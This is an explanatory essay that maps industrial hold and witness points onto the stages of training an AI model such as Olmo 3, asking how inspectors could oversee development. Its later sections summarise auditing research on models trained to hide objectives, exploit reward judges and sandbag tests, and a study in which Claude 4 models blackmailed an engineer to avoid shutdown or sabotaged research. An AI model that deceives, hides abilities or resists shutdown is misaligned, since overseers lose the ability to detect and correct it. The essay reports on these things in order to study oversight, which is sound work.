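# Hold points and witness points from industrial inspection, applied to AI development

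## Inspection plans in industry and the stages of building an AI model

Hold points and witness points are stages of a manufacturing job that an outsider has the right to attend. Work stops at a hold point until the outsider consents. At a witness point, the manufacturer must notify the outsider but need not wait for them. Buyers and public authorities use these points for boilers, pressure vessels, pipelines and similar equipment, where a hidden flaw can kill people and is hard to find after manufacture.

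Building a large AI model is also a long job done in stages, and the developer (the organisation that trains the model) does most of it out of public view. A government that wanted assurance about the result could in principle ask for the same rights as the buyer of a boiler, who can attend at chosen points and stop the work at some of them. Few writers on AI have used the engineers' terms, so most of the comparison is analogy. How far it holds depends on what inspectors do and on the steps in training a model and their order.

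### One pressure vessel, from plate to delivery

A pressure vessel is a closed container for gas or liquid under pressure. One example is a compressed-air tank for a chemical plant, a steel cylinder with a domed head at each end. The buyer, often through an engineering contractor, orders the tank and sets the specification, the manufacturer builds it, and a third-party inspector checks the work. In the United States and Canada, the inspector is usually an Authorized Inspector, who works for an inspection agency and holds a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the chief inspectors of states, cities and provinces. The rules for the work are in the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The tank must also satisfy the law of the state or province where the buyer will install it.

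*The National Board & ASME Guide* (2026) sets out the sequence that a manufacturer's quality manual should describe, starting when plate leaves the stockroom. Each plate has markings that link it to a test report on the steel, and the shop must transfer those markings when it cuts the plate so that every piece remains traceable. Workers then form the pieces, and welders join them under a written welding procedure. The inspector may call for a new test of that procedure, or of any welder, and watch it. Examiners use X-rays or ultrasound to look for flaws inside the welds. Some vessels then go through a furnace to relieve stresses from welding, and the inspector can review the furnace records. The manufacturer should refer any welded repair of a part that holds pressure to the inspector before starting the repair.

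A document called a traveler, or an equivalent checklist, follows the tank through the shop and has a column for the inspector to sign and date. Before production starts, the manufacturer shows it to the inspector, who marks the inspections he or she wants. Someone at the manufacturer must then notify the inspector before the work reaches any of those points.

When the buyer also wants its own checks, the parties put all the checks into an inspection and test plan. This table lists each stage of the job with its check, its acceptance criteria (the results, fixed in advance, that the stage must show to pass), its record, and each party's role. The trade guide *What Is ITP?* from Projectmaterials has one column for the manufacturer, one for the buyer and one for the third-party inspector. Here are four illustrative rows for the air tank.

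| Stage | Check | Acceptance criteria | Record | Manufacturer | Buyer | Third-party inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate arrives | Compare markings with the test report | Grade, thickness and strength as ordered | Material test report | Performs | Reviews record | Reviews record |
| Main seams welded | X-ray the welds | No flaw beyond the Code's limits | Examination report | Performs | Reviews record | Witness point |
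| Before final closure | Look inside the shell | Clean, correct dimensions, no visible defects | Signed checklist | Performs | Witness point | Hold point |
| Pressure test | Fill with water and raise the pressure | No leak or distortion at the specified pressure | Signed test report | Performs | Witness point | Hold point |

The person in the buyer's column is often a source inspector, who visits the supplier's works. The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes a recommended practice for this job. Even when the supplier is on the buyer's approved list, the source inspector verifies that the supplier's quality processes are working and that certain critical steps in the plan have been completed satisfactorily before fabrication ends or the goods ship. An engineering guide from Red-Bag adds a meeting beforehand, at which the inspector checks that the vendor has understood the order. Inspection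 companies sell the third-party work as a service. HSB's *Third Party Inspection Services* offers to monitor fabrication "in whole or in part" and to witness pressure tests. Inspectors are rarely in the shop every day, and much of the plan's value is that it directs their few visits to the stages where inspection matters most.

Many contracts end with a factory acceptance test, in which the manufacturer tests the finished article at its own works before shipment, against criteria in the contract, while the buyer or the buyer's representative watches. For a pump or a control panel, this means running the equipment. A plain tank has nothing to run, so the final pressure test and inspection serve as the acceptance test. Testing at the works means that an article that fails is still in the building with the people and tools that can repair it, and the buyer has not yet accepted it.

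After the pressure test, the manufacturer applies the ASME mark to the nameplate, which for most vessels requires the inspector's agreement. The manufacturer then completes a data report, which its representative signs before the inspector does, and the tank leaves for the plant.

### One AI model, from raw text to release

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which can be many billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time over an enormous quantity of examples. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the weights in a file called a checkpoint, which, despite its name, is not an inspection point.

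Commercial developers publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes nearly everything. In November 2025 it released its Olmo 3 models along with every stage, checkpoint, data set and dependency behind them, which Ai2 calls the "model flow" in its announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2 has newer models, including the Olmicro suite (*Introducing Olmicro*, 2026), but those are five small base models, so Olmo 3 is a better guide to the full sequence of training stages. The figures below come from the technical paper, also titled *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and are for Olmo 3 Think, the version with 32 billion weights that reasons step by step before answering. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A GPU is the kind of processor on which developers train models, here Nvidia's H100.

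| Stage | Data | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | 512 GPUs per run, about 1.5 days with merging and tests |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 GPUs, about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | Four parallel runs on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, then 12 hours of tests and merging |
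| Preference training | A set of 200,000 pairs of answers | 64 GPUs per run, about 18 hours for a full set of runs, but several days in practice because the cluster was unstable |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | About 5 days, and later another 21 days on 224 GPUs |

The work from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the research behind the training recipe, and the largest commercial models cost far more. The order of the stages also varies. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 3.1 did the long-context extension before mid-training, while those of GLM 4.5 did it after supervised fine-tuning. An inspection plan written for one model may therefore not fit the next.

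Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in ordinary text. Much of the important work comes earlier, in choosing that text. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded about 96 percent of them, mostly because they were spam, duplicates, or not in English. It added academic papers, code and mathematics, and chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing their scores.

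In mid-training, the model continues training on a much smaller selection of data, with a lot of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. This stage took a day and a half, compared with six weeks for pretraining, but the score on Ai2's group of mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during it. The length of a stage is evidently a poor guide to its importance. The long-context extension then prepares the model for documents of up to about 65,000 tokens.

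Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

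Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training meant to shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses. Olmo 3 has no separate stage for it. Ettinger and colleagues included 86,224 safety examples among the 2.25 million for supervised fine-tuning, a little under 4 percent, and 11,881 safety prompts in the preference set. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model, generated the responses in the supervised safety examples, much as a tank manufacturer buys finished heads from another shop. The reinforcement-learning set has no safety category, although some of its chat prompts come from the same older collection as the safety prompts.

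The largest recorded increase in the model's safety score came in a stage without safety data, so an inspector who attended only the stages with safety data would have missed it. On Ai2's tests the model scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference training, 68.8 after the first five days of reinforcement learning and 83.6 after the 21-day continuation. Because the figures start after supervised fine-tuning, they don't show how much that stage contributed.

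Evaluation happens throughout development. Ai2 tested checkpoints at each change of stage, and while it was working out the later stages on a smaller model, tests took 10 to 20 percent of its computing budget. Before choosing among candidate checkpoints, staff also ran what they call "vibe tests", in which they asked the checkpoints informal questions. Most of the formal tests measure ability in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The pre-deployment evaluation that matters to governments is narrower, covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards before anyone puts the model to use. It most closely resembles the factory acceptance test.

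The work on Olmo 3 also branched. Ai2 averaged the weights from its two mid-training runs, and made the final fine-tuned model by blending two checkpoints from runs with different settings. From the same base models it produced one family for reasoning, one for quick chat and one for research on reinforcement learning. A tank is one object with one serial number, whereas an inspector of Olmo 3 would have had to track multiple model files and how they were derived from one another.

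Ai2 released the weights for anyone to download, while many commercial developers keep theirs and sell access instead. The European Open Source AI Index entry *OLMo* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive. After the launch, Ai2 resumed the reinforcement-learning run and published the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think, the model with the safety score of 83.6.

A model can also be used well before release. Staff can begin using it inside the developer's own organisation, which is called internal deployment, as soon as a usable checkpoint exists. Training also involves running the model. During reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, 20 of the 28 machines only generated the model's attempts, and when an attempt was a computer program, Ai2 ran it on Amazon's cloud service to see whether it worked. A tank waiting for an inspector stands empty in the shop,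 but a developer could keep using a model whose release was on hold, unless the terms of the hold also covered internal use.

### Attesting a procedure and proving a property

At which of these moments could a developer be barred from continuing unless an outsider is present? And what could a government that does not trust the developer learn from the outsider's presence?

Pressure-vessel inspectors give only limited assurance when they sign. On ASME's *Form U-1A Manufacturer's Data Report for Pressure Vessels* (2025), the manufacturer certifies that design, material, construction and workmanship conform to the Code. The inspector states that, "to the best of my knowledge and belief", the manufacturer built the vessel in accordance with the Code, but disclaims any warranty concerning the vessel and any liability for injury or damage connected with the inspection. Governments accept the form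 on those terms. For example, a US rule reproduced by FindLaw (2025) requires the manufacturer of a vessel subject to shop inspection to deliver the original of its data report to the Coast Guard's inspector.

So the signature attests that the manufacturer followed a procedure. The buyer wants a tank that will not burst, and in this trade following the procedure is good evidence of that, because the Code is based on long experience of which steels, thicknesses and welds survive in service. The pressure test also checks fairly directly that the tank will not burst, by loading it beyond its working pressure.

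AI developers have no comparable rulebook linking a training method to safe behaviour. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think share every stage up to the point where the first reinforcement-learning run paused. An inspector could have signed the same record for both until then, but their safety scores differ by almost 15 points. The scores are also weaker evidence than a pressure test, because they sample the model's behaviour on one set of prompts and users will write others.

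A government that distrusts the developer also needs to know whether the record matches the training run. Ettinger and colleagues note that the training mixtures Ai2 released are reconstructions of the data its runs sampled. A reader who trusts Ai2 will accept that, but a government that suspected the developer would want its own inspector, or some technical substitute, present when the data went in. That inspector could confirm which data and machines produced the checkpoint without knowing whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

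## Hold points, witness points, review points and surveillance

The type of inspection point in the plan determines whether an inspector who attends a training run can stop it or only watch. Industry uses four types. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP, 2020) defines all four in its purchasing specification for welding pressure equipment: hold (H), witness (W), surveillance (S) and review (R).

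A hold point stops the work, as with the air tank, until a named party gives its release (recorded consent). A witness point requires only advance notice. At a review point, the inspector checks the records of a stage without attending it. Under surveillance, the inspector watches work in progress at times the inspector chooses, and the work does not have to stop.

The surest way to tell hold points, witness points, review points and surveillance apart is by their default rule, which is what happens if the inspector never turns up and never replies.

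| Type | What the inspector does | If the inspector is absent or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold point | Attends or reads the evidence, then releases | Work stays stopped |
| Witness point | May attend after notice | Work goes ahead when the notice period ends |
| Review point | Checks the records | Work continues, unless the plan also makes the record a hold point |
| Surveillance | Watches at times of his or her own choosing | No effect, because the work was never waiting |

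The labels combine two separate things, how the inspector checks a stage and whether the work has to wait, so a plan can put a hold on a document as well as on a weld. The *Hold Point Matrix* from SA Water, a South Australian utility, makes the inspection and test plan itself a hold point. The contractor must submit the plan at least 10 working days before the work starts.

### The wording in US nuclear rules

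Appendix B to Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations sets 18 quality assurance criteria for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Criterion X, on inspection, describes mandatory inspection hold points. The applicant's designated representative must witness or inspect the work at each hold point, and work "shall not proceed" beyond it without that representative's consent. If a job requires hold points, the appropriate documents must identify each one.

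The representative works for the applicant (the company that wants to build or run the plant), not the NRC. So the company stops its own workers and suppliers at these points, while the regulator checks that the company's system works. The inspectors must be different people from those who did the work, but they can belong to the same organisation. Criterion X doesn't list the stages that need a hold. Its sentence on hold points begins with "if", so the requirement for one at a particular stage must come from somewhere else, such as a code or a contract.

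The parallel rule for storing spent nuclear fuel, NRC's *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection*, has almost the same sentence, but with "should not" proceed instead of "shall not". A hold point at a fuel store is probably still mandatory, even though lawyers normally read "shall" as a duty and "should" as advice. In both rules the phrase only describes what a hold point is, and the documents that create the point impose the stop. However, a supplier disputing a stopped job could cite the word "should". A March 2026 amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* did not change the stricter wording of Criterion X.

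Neither rule gives a notice period or a deadline for the representative's answer. A hold point can function without them, because work cannot proceed without consent, but a contractor with an idle crew needs to know how long it may have to wait. Construction specifications supply those details.

### A hold point from notice to release

*PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025), from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, sets out the procedure for the department's major projects. The department is the client, a contractor does the building, and on some projects an independent Construction Verifier attends inspections. Suppose the contractor has laid a drainage pipe in an open trench, and the plan has a hold point before anyone fills the trench. Inspections like this one usually concern work that later construction will hide, according to Acumen's *Mandatory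 inspections*, a guide for Australian architects.

Each week the contractor sends the department a schedule of the hold and witness points due in the following two weeks. When the pipe is ready, the contractor first inspects it and decides whether it meets the contract. The contractor may give notice only after this inspection, and must include all the information that demonstrates compliance. If the information is incomplete, or the pipe is not yet ready for inspection, the contractor has not reached the hold point and must give notice again.

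For a physical inspection, the standard notice is one business day plus reasonable travel time. The department has 10 business days to review most documents, five to review a proposal to test less often, and no time limit where the contract gives the period as "as required". Some older clauses in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications (UFGS), which US government agencies use as templates for construction contracts, require at least 14 days' notice of a final acceptance inspection. If the contractor is not ready, the government can bill it for the extra cost of inspecting. Another UFGS clause requires 15 days' notice of system tests, and the contractor can give that notice only after the government has approved the test plan in writing.

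If a verifier is to attend, the department decides within one business day of receiving the verifier's recommendation. Otherwise, the department must attend at the notified time. The inspector compares the pipe with the acceptance criteria in the inspection and test plan. The contractor must copy these criteria from the contract, with enough of the surrounding text that the person signing knows which requirement the signature covers. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, also requires ship repairers to keep the accept/reject criteria at the site of each test that requires notifying the government.

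The department must then either release the hold point or explain why it cannot and what might make release possible. The plan's forms have a space to record approval. In the Northern Territory Government's *Standard Specification for Roadworks Hold Witness Points* (2020), each hold point has a box for initials and a date. One hold point is approval to begin blasting, where the inspector has no finished work to look at and is giving permission. Transport for NSW's *QA Specification Q6 Quality Management (Major Works)* (2024), which governs road and bridge contracts in New South Wales, requires written authorisation. It sets out each hold point under three headings: the process on hold, what the contractor must submit, and what the client will consider before releasing it.

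The contractor may fill the trench once it has the release. Until then, it can usually keep working elsewhere on the site. An earlier South Australian specification, *PC QA1 Quality Management Requirements*, defines a hold point as one beyond which "the subsequent activity" cannot proceed, so work unrelated to that activity can continue.

### When the work fails

If a joint in the pipe doesn't meet the criteria, the contractor has one business day after identifying the fault to send South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport a non-conformance notice. The contractor then sends a fuller non-conformance report with the test records, the proposed repair and, if the department asks for it, an analysis of the cause.

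That report is also a hold point, with 10 business days for review. Until the department releases it, the contractor may not repair the joint, cover it or carry out any subsequent work. There is another hold point after the repair, with 10 days' notice, before anyone may cover the joint. If the department used both periods in full, the contractor would wait about three and a half weeks, on top of the time needed to write the report and fix the pipe.

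Transport for NSW is more lenient with small faults and doesn't require a report if the contractor can correct the work by repeating the original process. For any other fault, the contractor has two working days to submit a report with the root cause and a proposed repair, and must then wait for release before starting the repair. The contractor bears the cost of both the repair and the delay.

The contractor also remains responsible for work that passes. Under the South Australian specification, it keeps all its liabilities even if the inspector overlooked a defect at a hold point. The law firm Cohen Seglias, citing a line of contract appeals, writes that inspectors on US government contracts are there for the government's benefit, and that their presence or absence does not shift responsibility for the work. This fits the disclaimers that pressure-vessel inspectors make when they sign a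 data report. A developer who obtained a release for an AI model under similar terms could not later offer the release as proof that the model was safe.

### The same stage as a witness point

If the plan made the pipe a witness point, the contractor would still inspect it, send the evidence and give notice. The inspector could then attend or stay away. In South Australia, the department can release the witness point or object with reasons. If it does neither before the period ends, the contractor may fill the trench.

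If the department does not respond, the contractor may continue, but the work has not been approved. When the department chooses not to inspect, the contractor builds everything beyond the witness point at its own risk. The contractor must record evidence that the pipe complied, and the department can still declare the work non-conforming if it turns out that the pipe did not comply.

Since the right to proceed depends on having given notice, the contractor needs proof of it in case an inspector who missed a test claims not to have been told. NAVSEA uses the term "(G)-Points" for tests and inspections that require notice to the government. For these, it wants the plan to record the date, the time, the government representative whom the contractor notified and the one who attended.

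### Review points and surveillance

The South Australian specification has no separate category of review point. It divides its hold and witness points into those about construction quality and those about documentation. For example, the contractor must submit its register of work lots (portions of work tracked as units) every month, as a witness point with 10 business days for review. Nobody attends an inspection, so in practice this is a review point with a default rule that the contractor may carry on if the department has no comment.

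Inspectors can carry out surveillance without an appointment. The department can audit the contractor's activities without notice, although it must give five business days' notice before auditing the quality management system. The NRC has much stronger rights. A company with a reactor licence or construction permit must, on request, provide rent-free office space for the regulator's inspectors, and the regulation suggests 250 square feet at a site with a single reactor. Once inspectors have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules, they get the same immediate access as regular employees. At a power reactor, staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can therefore see work that nobody has prepared for, which is very hard to do at a witness point.

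Surveillance does not itself stop work, but it can lead to a hold point. If Transport for NSW finds a condition that threatens quality, it may demand corrective action and add a new hold point to the process concerned, so contractors may face holds that were not in the plan they signed.

### Waivers and conditional releases

Inspecting parties often waive an inspection they consider unnecessary. A waiver is a recorded decision to give up the right to inspect at a point. At a hold point, the contractor needs this record to go ahead without an inspection, because an absent inspector may just be late. At a witness point, work can go ahead without a waiver, but an early one may let the contractor proceed before the notice period ends, if the contract allows it.

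A waiver drops the inspection but leaves the requirement in force. It differs from a concession, in which the client knowingly accepts work that falls short of the requirement. Transport for NSW can grant concessions, and some of its specifications allow it to accept substandard work for a fixed deduction.

With a conditional release, the inspector lets the work continue but attaches terms. The South Australian department allows this only for design documents. For physical work, its nearest equivalent is a procedure that lets the contractor cover work before the test results arrive, if the test is likely to take more than 48 hours. The contractor must state when the results will arrive, how it will identify and trace the covered work, and what it will do if the work fails. It must also show from past work that the risk is low. The department has 10 business days to review this, so a contractor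 with a three-day test would do better to wait for the result unless it had asked well ahead.

In South Australia that submission is a witness point, and the contractor may cover the work if the department doesn't answer. Transport for NSW has a very similar procedure for tests of 48 hours or more, but the contractor must leave the trench open until the agency gives its approval.

### One label with several meanings

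Practitioners disagree about what a witness point is. In *QC Inspection Types*, pharmaQC (2004) asked the American Welding Society's online forum about the term, having assumed it meant the same as a hold. One reply described witness points as steps too minor to need inspection every time, such as the fit-up of parts before welding, which the inspector looks at when he happens to be nearby. Another said that a witness point required both inspection and acceptance, and that work could continue in the meantime only if it didn't obstruct the check.

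Under that stricter definition, the inspector can come late, but someone must still inspect the weld before the next layer of work covers it. This amounts to a hold point slightly later in the process. A third member advised pharmaQC to check the company's own quality manual first, because people interpret these terms so differently.

An old forum thread cannot show how common each usage is, but current documents also differ. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a building contractor's guide, uses the loose definition: the assigned party may take the opportunity to inspect, and "subsequent work may proceed". Transport for NSW defines a witness point by prior notice and optional attendance, and does not mention objections. In South Australia, a witness point amounts to a hold point that lapses if nobody objects. An objection stops the work until the contractor has dealt with it and resubmitted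 or given notice again.

So a reader who finds a W in a plan still has to check the clause to learn how much notice is required, who may respond, how a lack of response is treated and whether an objection stops the work. Some buyers set these terms separately for each product. IOGP's *Quality Requirements for Control Valves* (2026), for instance, sets out how far the purchaser proposes to intervene.

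### Hard cases

If an inspector attends a South Australian hold point and refuses to sign, the work stays stopped, even if the refusal is unreasonable. The department must give its reasons, but if it doesn't, the contractor still can't proceed and would have to seek compensation for the delay under other parts of the contract. At a witness point, a stated objection stops the work, but if the inspector leaves dissatisfied and sends no comment, the contractor may proceed once the period ends.

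Holidays cause trouble when a contract counts some periods in business days and others in plain days. A contractor who gives one business day's notice on the Thursday before Easter can expect the inspector on the following Tuesday. But the South Australian notice period for repaired work is "10 days", not business days, so it could end on a public holiday. That does little harm at a hold point, because work still needs a release after the notice period ends. But where work may start if the inspector doesn't reply, the contractor could lawfully go ahead while the inspector's office was closed.

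A contractor who fills a trench without a release has broken the contract, even if a camera later shows that every joint is good. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport separates faults in the works from failures in the contractor's conduct, which it calls system non-conformances, and skipping a hold point appears to be one of those. A system non-conformance requires a notice within two business days and a report that is itself a hold point. Under Melbourne Water's *Provision of notice 3.9*, the utility will not accept works unless the specified inspections have taken place to its satisfaction. Clients have little choice but to be this strict, because a contractor who expected forgiveness whenever the pipe turned out well would have little reason to wait.

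If the stage was a witness point and the contractor gave proper notice, it did nothing wrong by continuing. The South Australian text is slightly awkward here, because the contractor may not close a work lot until it shows that all the relevant hold and witness points "have been released", and the department does not release a point by failing to respond. Presumably the department accepts a witness point that has lapsed under the rules, but a careful contractor would ask for written confirmation.

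A hold remains in force if the person who signed the release had no authority to do so. Criterion X requires the consent of the designated representative, and Transport for NSW requires authorisation from the client, so a signature from a site engineer without that authority satisfies neither. South Australia lets the department delegate the power to release holds, and requires the contractor to list any delegations in its register of hold and witness points, so the contractor can check the name before starting work. If the client misled the contractor about who could sign, general contract law might affect who pays for the mistake, but nobody with the right authority has agreed to the work.

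Finally, a contract or regulation may impose a fixed waiting period with no inspector. A contractor for Transport for NSW may not begin work that needs inspection and testing until at least 14 days after submitting its complete quality plan, or 21 days if the job includes design. The clause doesn't require anyone to release the plan. If the contract counts calendar days, a contractor that submits its plan on 20 December could start work in the first days of January, when the people who should have read the plan may still be on leave. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Requirements* (2002) required a contractor responsible for a US Department of Energy nuclear facility to submit its quality programme for approval, but allowed the contractor to regard it as approved after 90 days unless the department had acted.

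Both periods give an authority time to object, but the work can go ahead if the authority doesn't respond, so neither is a hold point, however long it lasts. A waiting period is useful only if the authority has people to read the submission and the power to stop the work before the period ends. The same applies to waiting periods in rules on AI.

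## When work must be watched instead of checked afterwards

Hold points cost money because a crew and its equipment may stand idle until the inspector comes. Engineers therefore keep them for stages where a later check would come too late or miss the fault. Sometimes the next step hides the work, as backfill hides a drainage pipe. Other faults are cheap to correct at first but very costly once later work depends on them. A manufacturer can send back a plate of the wrong steel on the day it arrives, but may have to scrap the whole shell after welding the plate in. Some faults also leave no trace that an ordinary inspection could find later.

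Welds are the standard example of work whose faults can escape later inspection. An X-ray of a welded vessel shows cavities and trapped slag, but not whether the metal is brittle. A weld that cooled too fast can look perfect on film and still crack in cold weather. To measure its toughness, somebody has to cut a piece out and break it, which ruins the vessel. Engineers call welding a special process because nobody can fully verify the result by inspecting the finished product.

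### How a welding procedure qualifies

Criterion IX of Appendix B, the US nuclear quality rules, lists welding, heat treatment and non-destructive testing as special processes. It requires qualified people to carry them out using qualified procedures, but doesn't mention having an inspector present. So when a result can't be inspected afterwards, the rule relies mainly on proving the method in advance. Non-destructive testing is on the list because an examiner who sets up an ultrasonic scan badly may report a clean weld, and the mistake won't be visible from the report alone.

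For pressure vessels, the ASME Code describes how to prove a welding method. An engineer writes down the procedure, including the type of steel, filler metal, thickness and preheat temperature. A welder then follows it to join two test plates while someone records the actual values. A laboratory cuts strips from across the joint, typically pulling two until they break and bending four into a U shape. The pulled strips must generally reach the minimum strength specified for the steel, and any opening in the bent strips must not exceed about 3 millimetres. If the vessel will work in the cold, the laboratory also strikes notched pieces with a pendulum to measure toughness.

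The Code also lists essential variables, which are the parts of a welding procedure that could affect the strength of the joint if changed. A manufacturer that moves to a different group of steels, or drops the furnace treatment after welding, has to make and break new test plates. Each welder takes a separate skill test.

Watching production is useful only after a laboratory has destructively tested samples made the same way. The inspector can then compare the filler, the heating and the current with the values on the sheet, and a match is good evidence that the weld is sound. Appendix B takes a similar approach to design. *Design Control*, a guide for NRC inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reproduces the rule that any test programme used to verify a design feature must include testing a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.

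### The argument for an inspector during training

Writers on AI have not argued for inspectors in training runs in these engineering terms. Adapted from the special process, the argument would go like this:

1. Some properties that matter for safety cannot be established from the finished model.
2. Watching the training tells an inspector something about those properties.
3. Reading the records later would tell the inspector less.
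4. So some stages of training need an inspector present.

The argument for watching AI development as it happens has to rest mainly on faults that later inspection can't find, because the other engineering grounds are weaker for AI. Later training changes the weights, but it doesn't put earlier work out of reach the way burying a pipe does. If the developer keeps its checkpoints, an inspector can load any of them months later and test the model as it was at that point in training. Faults are also often easier to undo. A developer that discovers a bad fine-tuning run can go back to the base model and repeat a few days' work. However, a fault in the pretraining data is much harder to correct, and a developer can't recall weights it has published.

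The decisive test of a weld destroys it, but an inspector can copy a model's weights and retrain or damage the copy as much as the test requires. Testing is still difficult because a model can receive far more prompts than anyone could try, and a fault may appear in response to only a few of them.

### What auditors find in a finished model

Researchers use auditing games to measure how much an inspector could find. One group deliberately trains a model to have a fault, and people who haven't been told what the fault is try to find it. In an influential example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic judges that grade answers during training, even by exploiting the judges' known errors. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

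Of the four teams that investigated, three could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to show how much access to the weights, access to the data and the teams' skill each contributed to the result.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how an AI investigator replayed the same game. The paper is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and ran the original game. A single investigator succeeded 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42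 percent. The most useful aids were tools for examining the model's internal workings and a search engine for its training data. Because Anthropic also used this game while developing the investigator, the rates may somewhat overstate its ability.

A single model with a single secret is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. They implanted each behaviour in some models using sample conversations that displayed it, and in others using invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

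The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It could make ten guesses about each target model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Its success rate was 35.5 percent with ordinary conversation alone and 58 percent with the best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and it gave almost no benefit under the stronger training against confession. The model in Marks and colleagues' game had also learned about its objective from invented documents, so the success of three teams out of four may overstate what auditors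 can usually do. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Dangerous abilities are a somewhat different problem from hidden motives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some of the five models in the main game concealed their abilities during tests, and the auditors had to identify which. After 160 person-hours they had classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless models. They were then given another 80 person-hours and allowed to retrain the models, and they got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

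But retraining on a single correct worked example did reveal what the models could do, restoring full performance in every model that had been holding back. The auditors still struggled to identify those models because the same retraining sometimes improved models that had not been holding back. A government deciding whether a model is dangerous mostly needs to know what it can do, whether or not it hid the ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform on cue than in a model that conceals its abilities for its own reasons.

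All of these faults were deliberate. Accidental faults may be easier to detect, since nobody has worked to hide them. But a government that distrusts the developer is worried about deliberate concealment, so the games are fairly relevant to its concern. The exact success rates will soon be out of date. Stronger AI auditors should find more faults, but the models they examine are also becoming harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who relies on written reasoning will therefore see less of how the model reached its answer.

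The claim that some safety properties cannot be established from the finished model is therefore only partly true. Auditors can find faults in a model, but they cannot yet show that it has no hidden behaviour. A tester who is allowed to retrain a copy of the model has a reasonable chance of getting a useful answer about whether it has dangerous abilities.

### The missing qualification test for safety training

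If checking the finished model can't show how it will behave, watching its training helps only if what the inspector sees predicts that behavior. In welding, breaking test plates establishes that connection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a search for an equivalent in safety fine-tuning.

The researchers started from a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model given a goal and threatened with shutdown would sometimes blackmail an engineer to prevent the shutdown. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

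| Training data added | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

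An inspector who attended the run behind the 15 percent figure could have read about 10,000 transcripts, and in every one the AI resisted the temptation. The inspector would have found no reason in the data or the process to refuse to sign, yet the training achieved little. An inspector might well have questioned the set of advice conversations, which looks much less relevant to blackmail, but it worked as well as a set 28 times larger. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

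Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice conversations in several steps, then tested what happened when they skipped some of the steps. Without the rewriting of the prompts, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles, it rose to 19 percent. In welding terms, the final rewrite looks like an essential variable. Nobody would have known to check for it without the experiment, though an inspector could easily confirm that the developer had done it.

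When Anthropic trained Claude 4, it had all the data and assessed the models' behaviour while training was still under way. An outside inspector is unlikely to be in as good a position. The assessment revealed the problem but not its cause. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on habits from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap was largely responsible, since most of the safety data consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test had the model use tools. They came to this view by training further models and comparing them.

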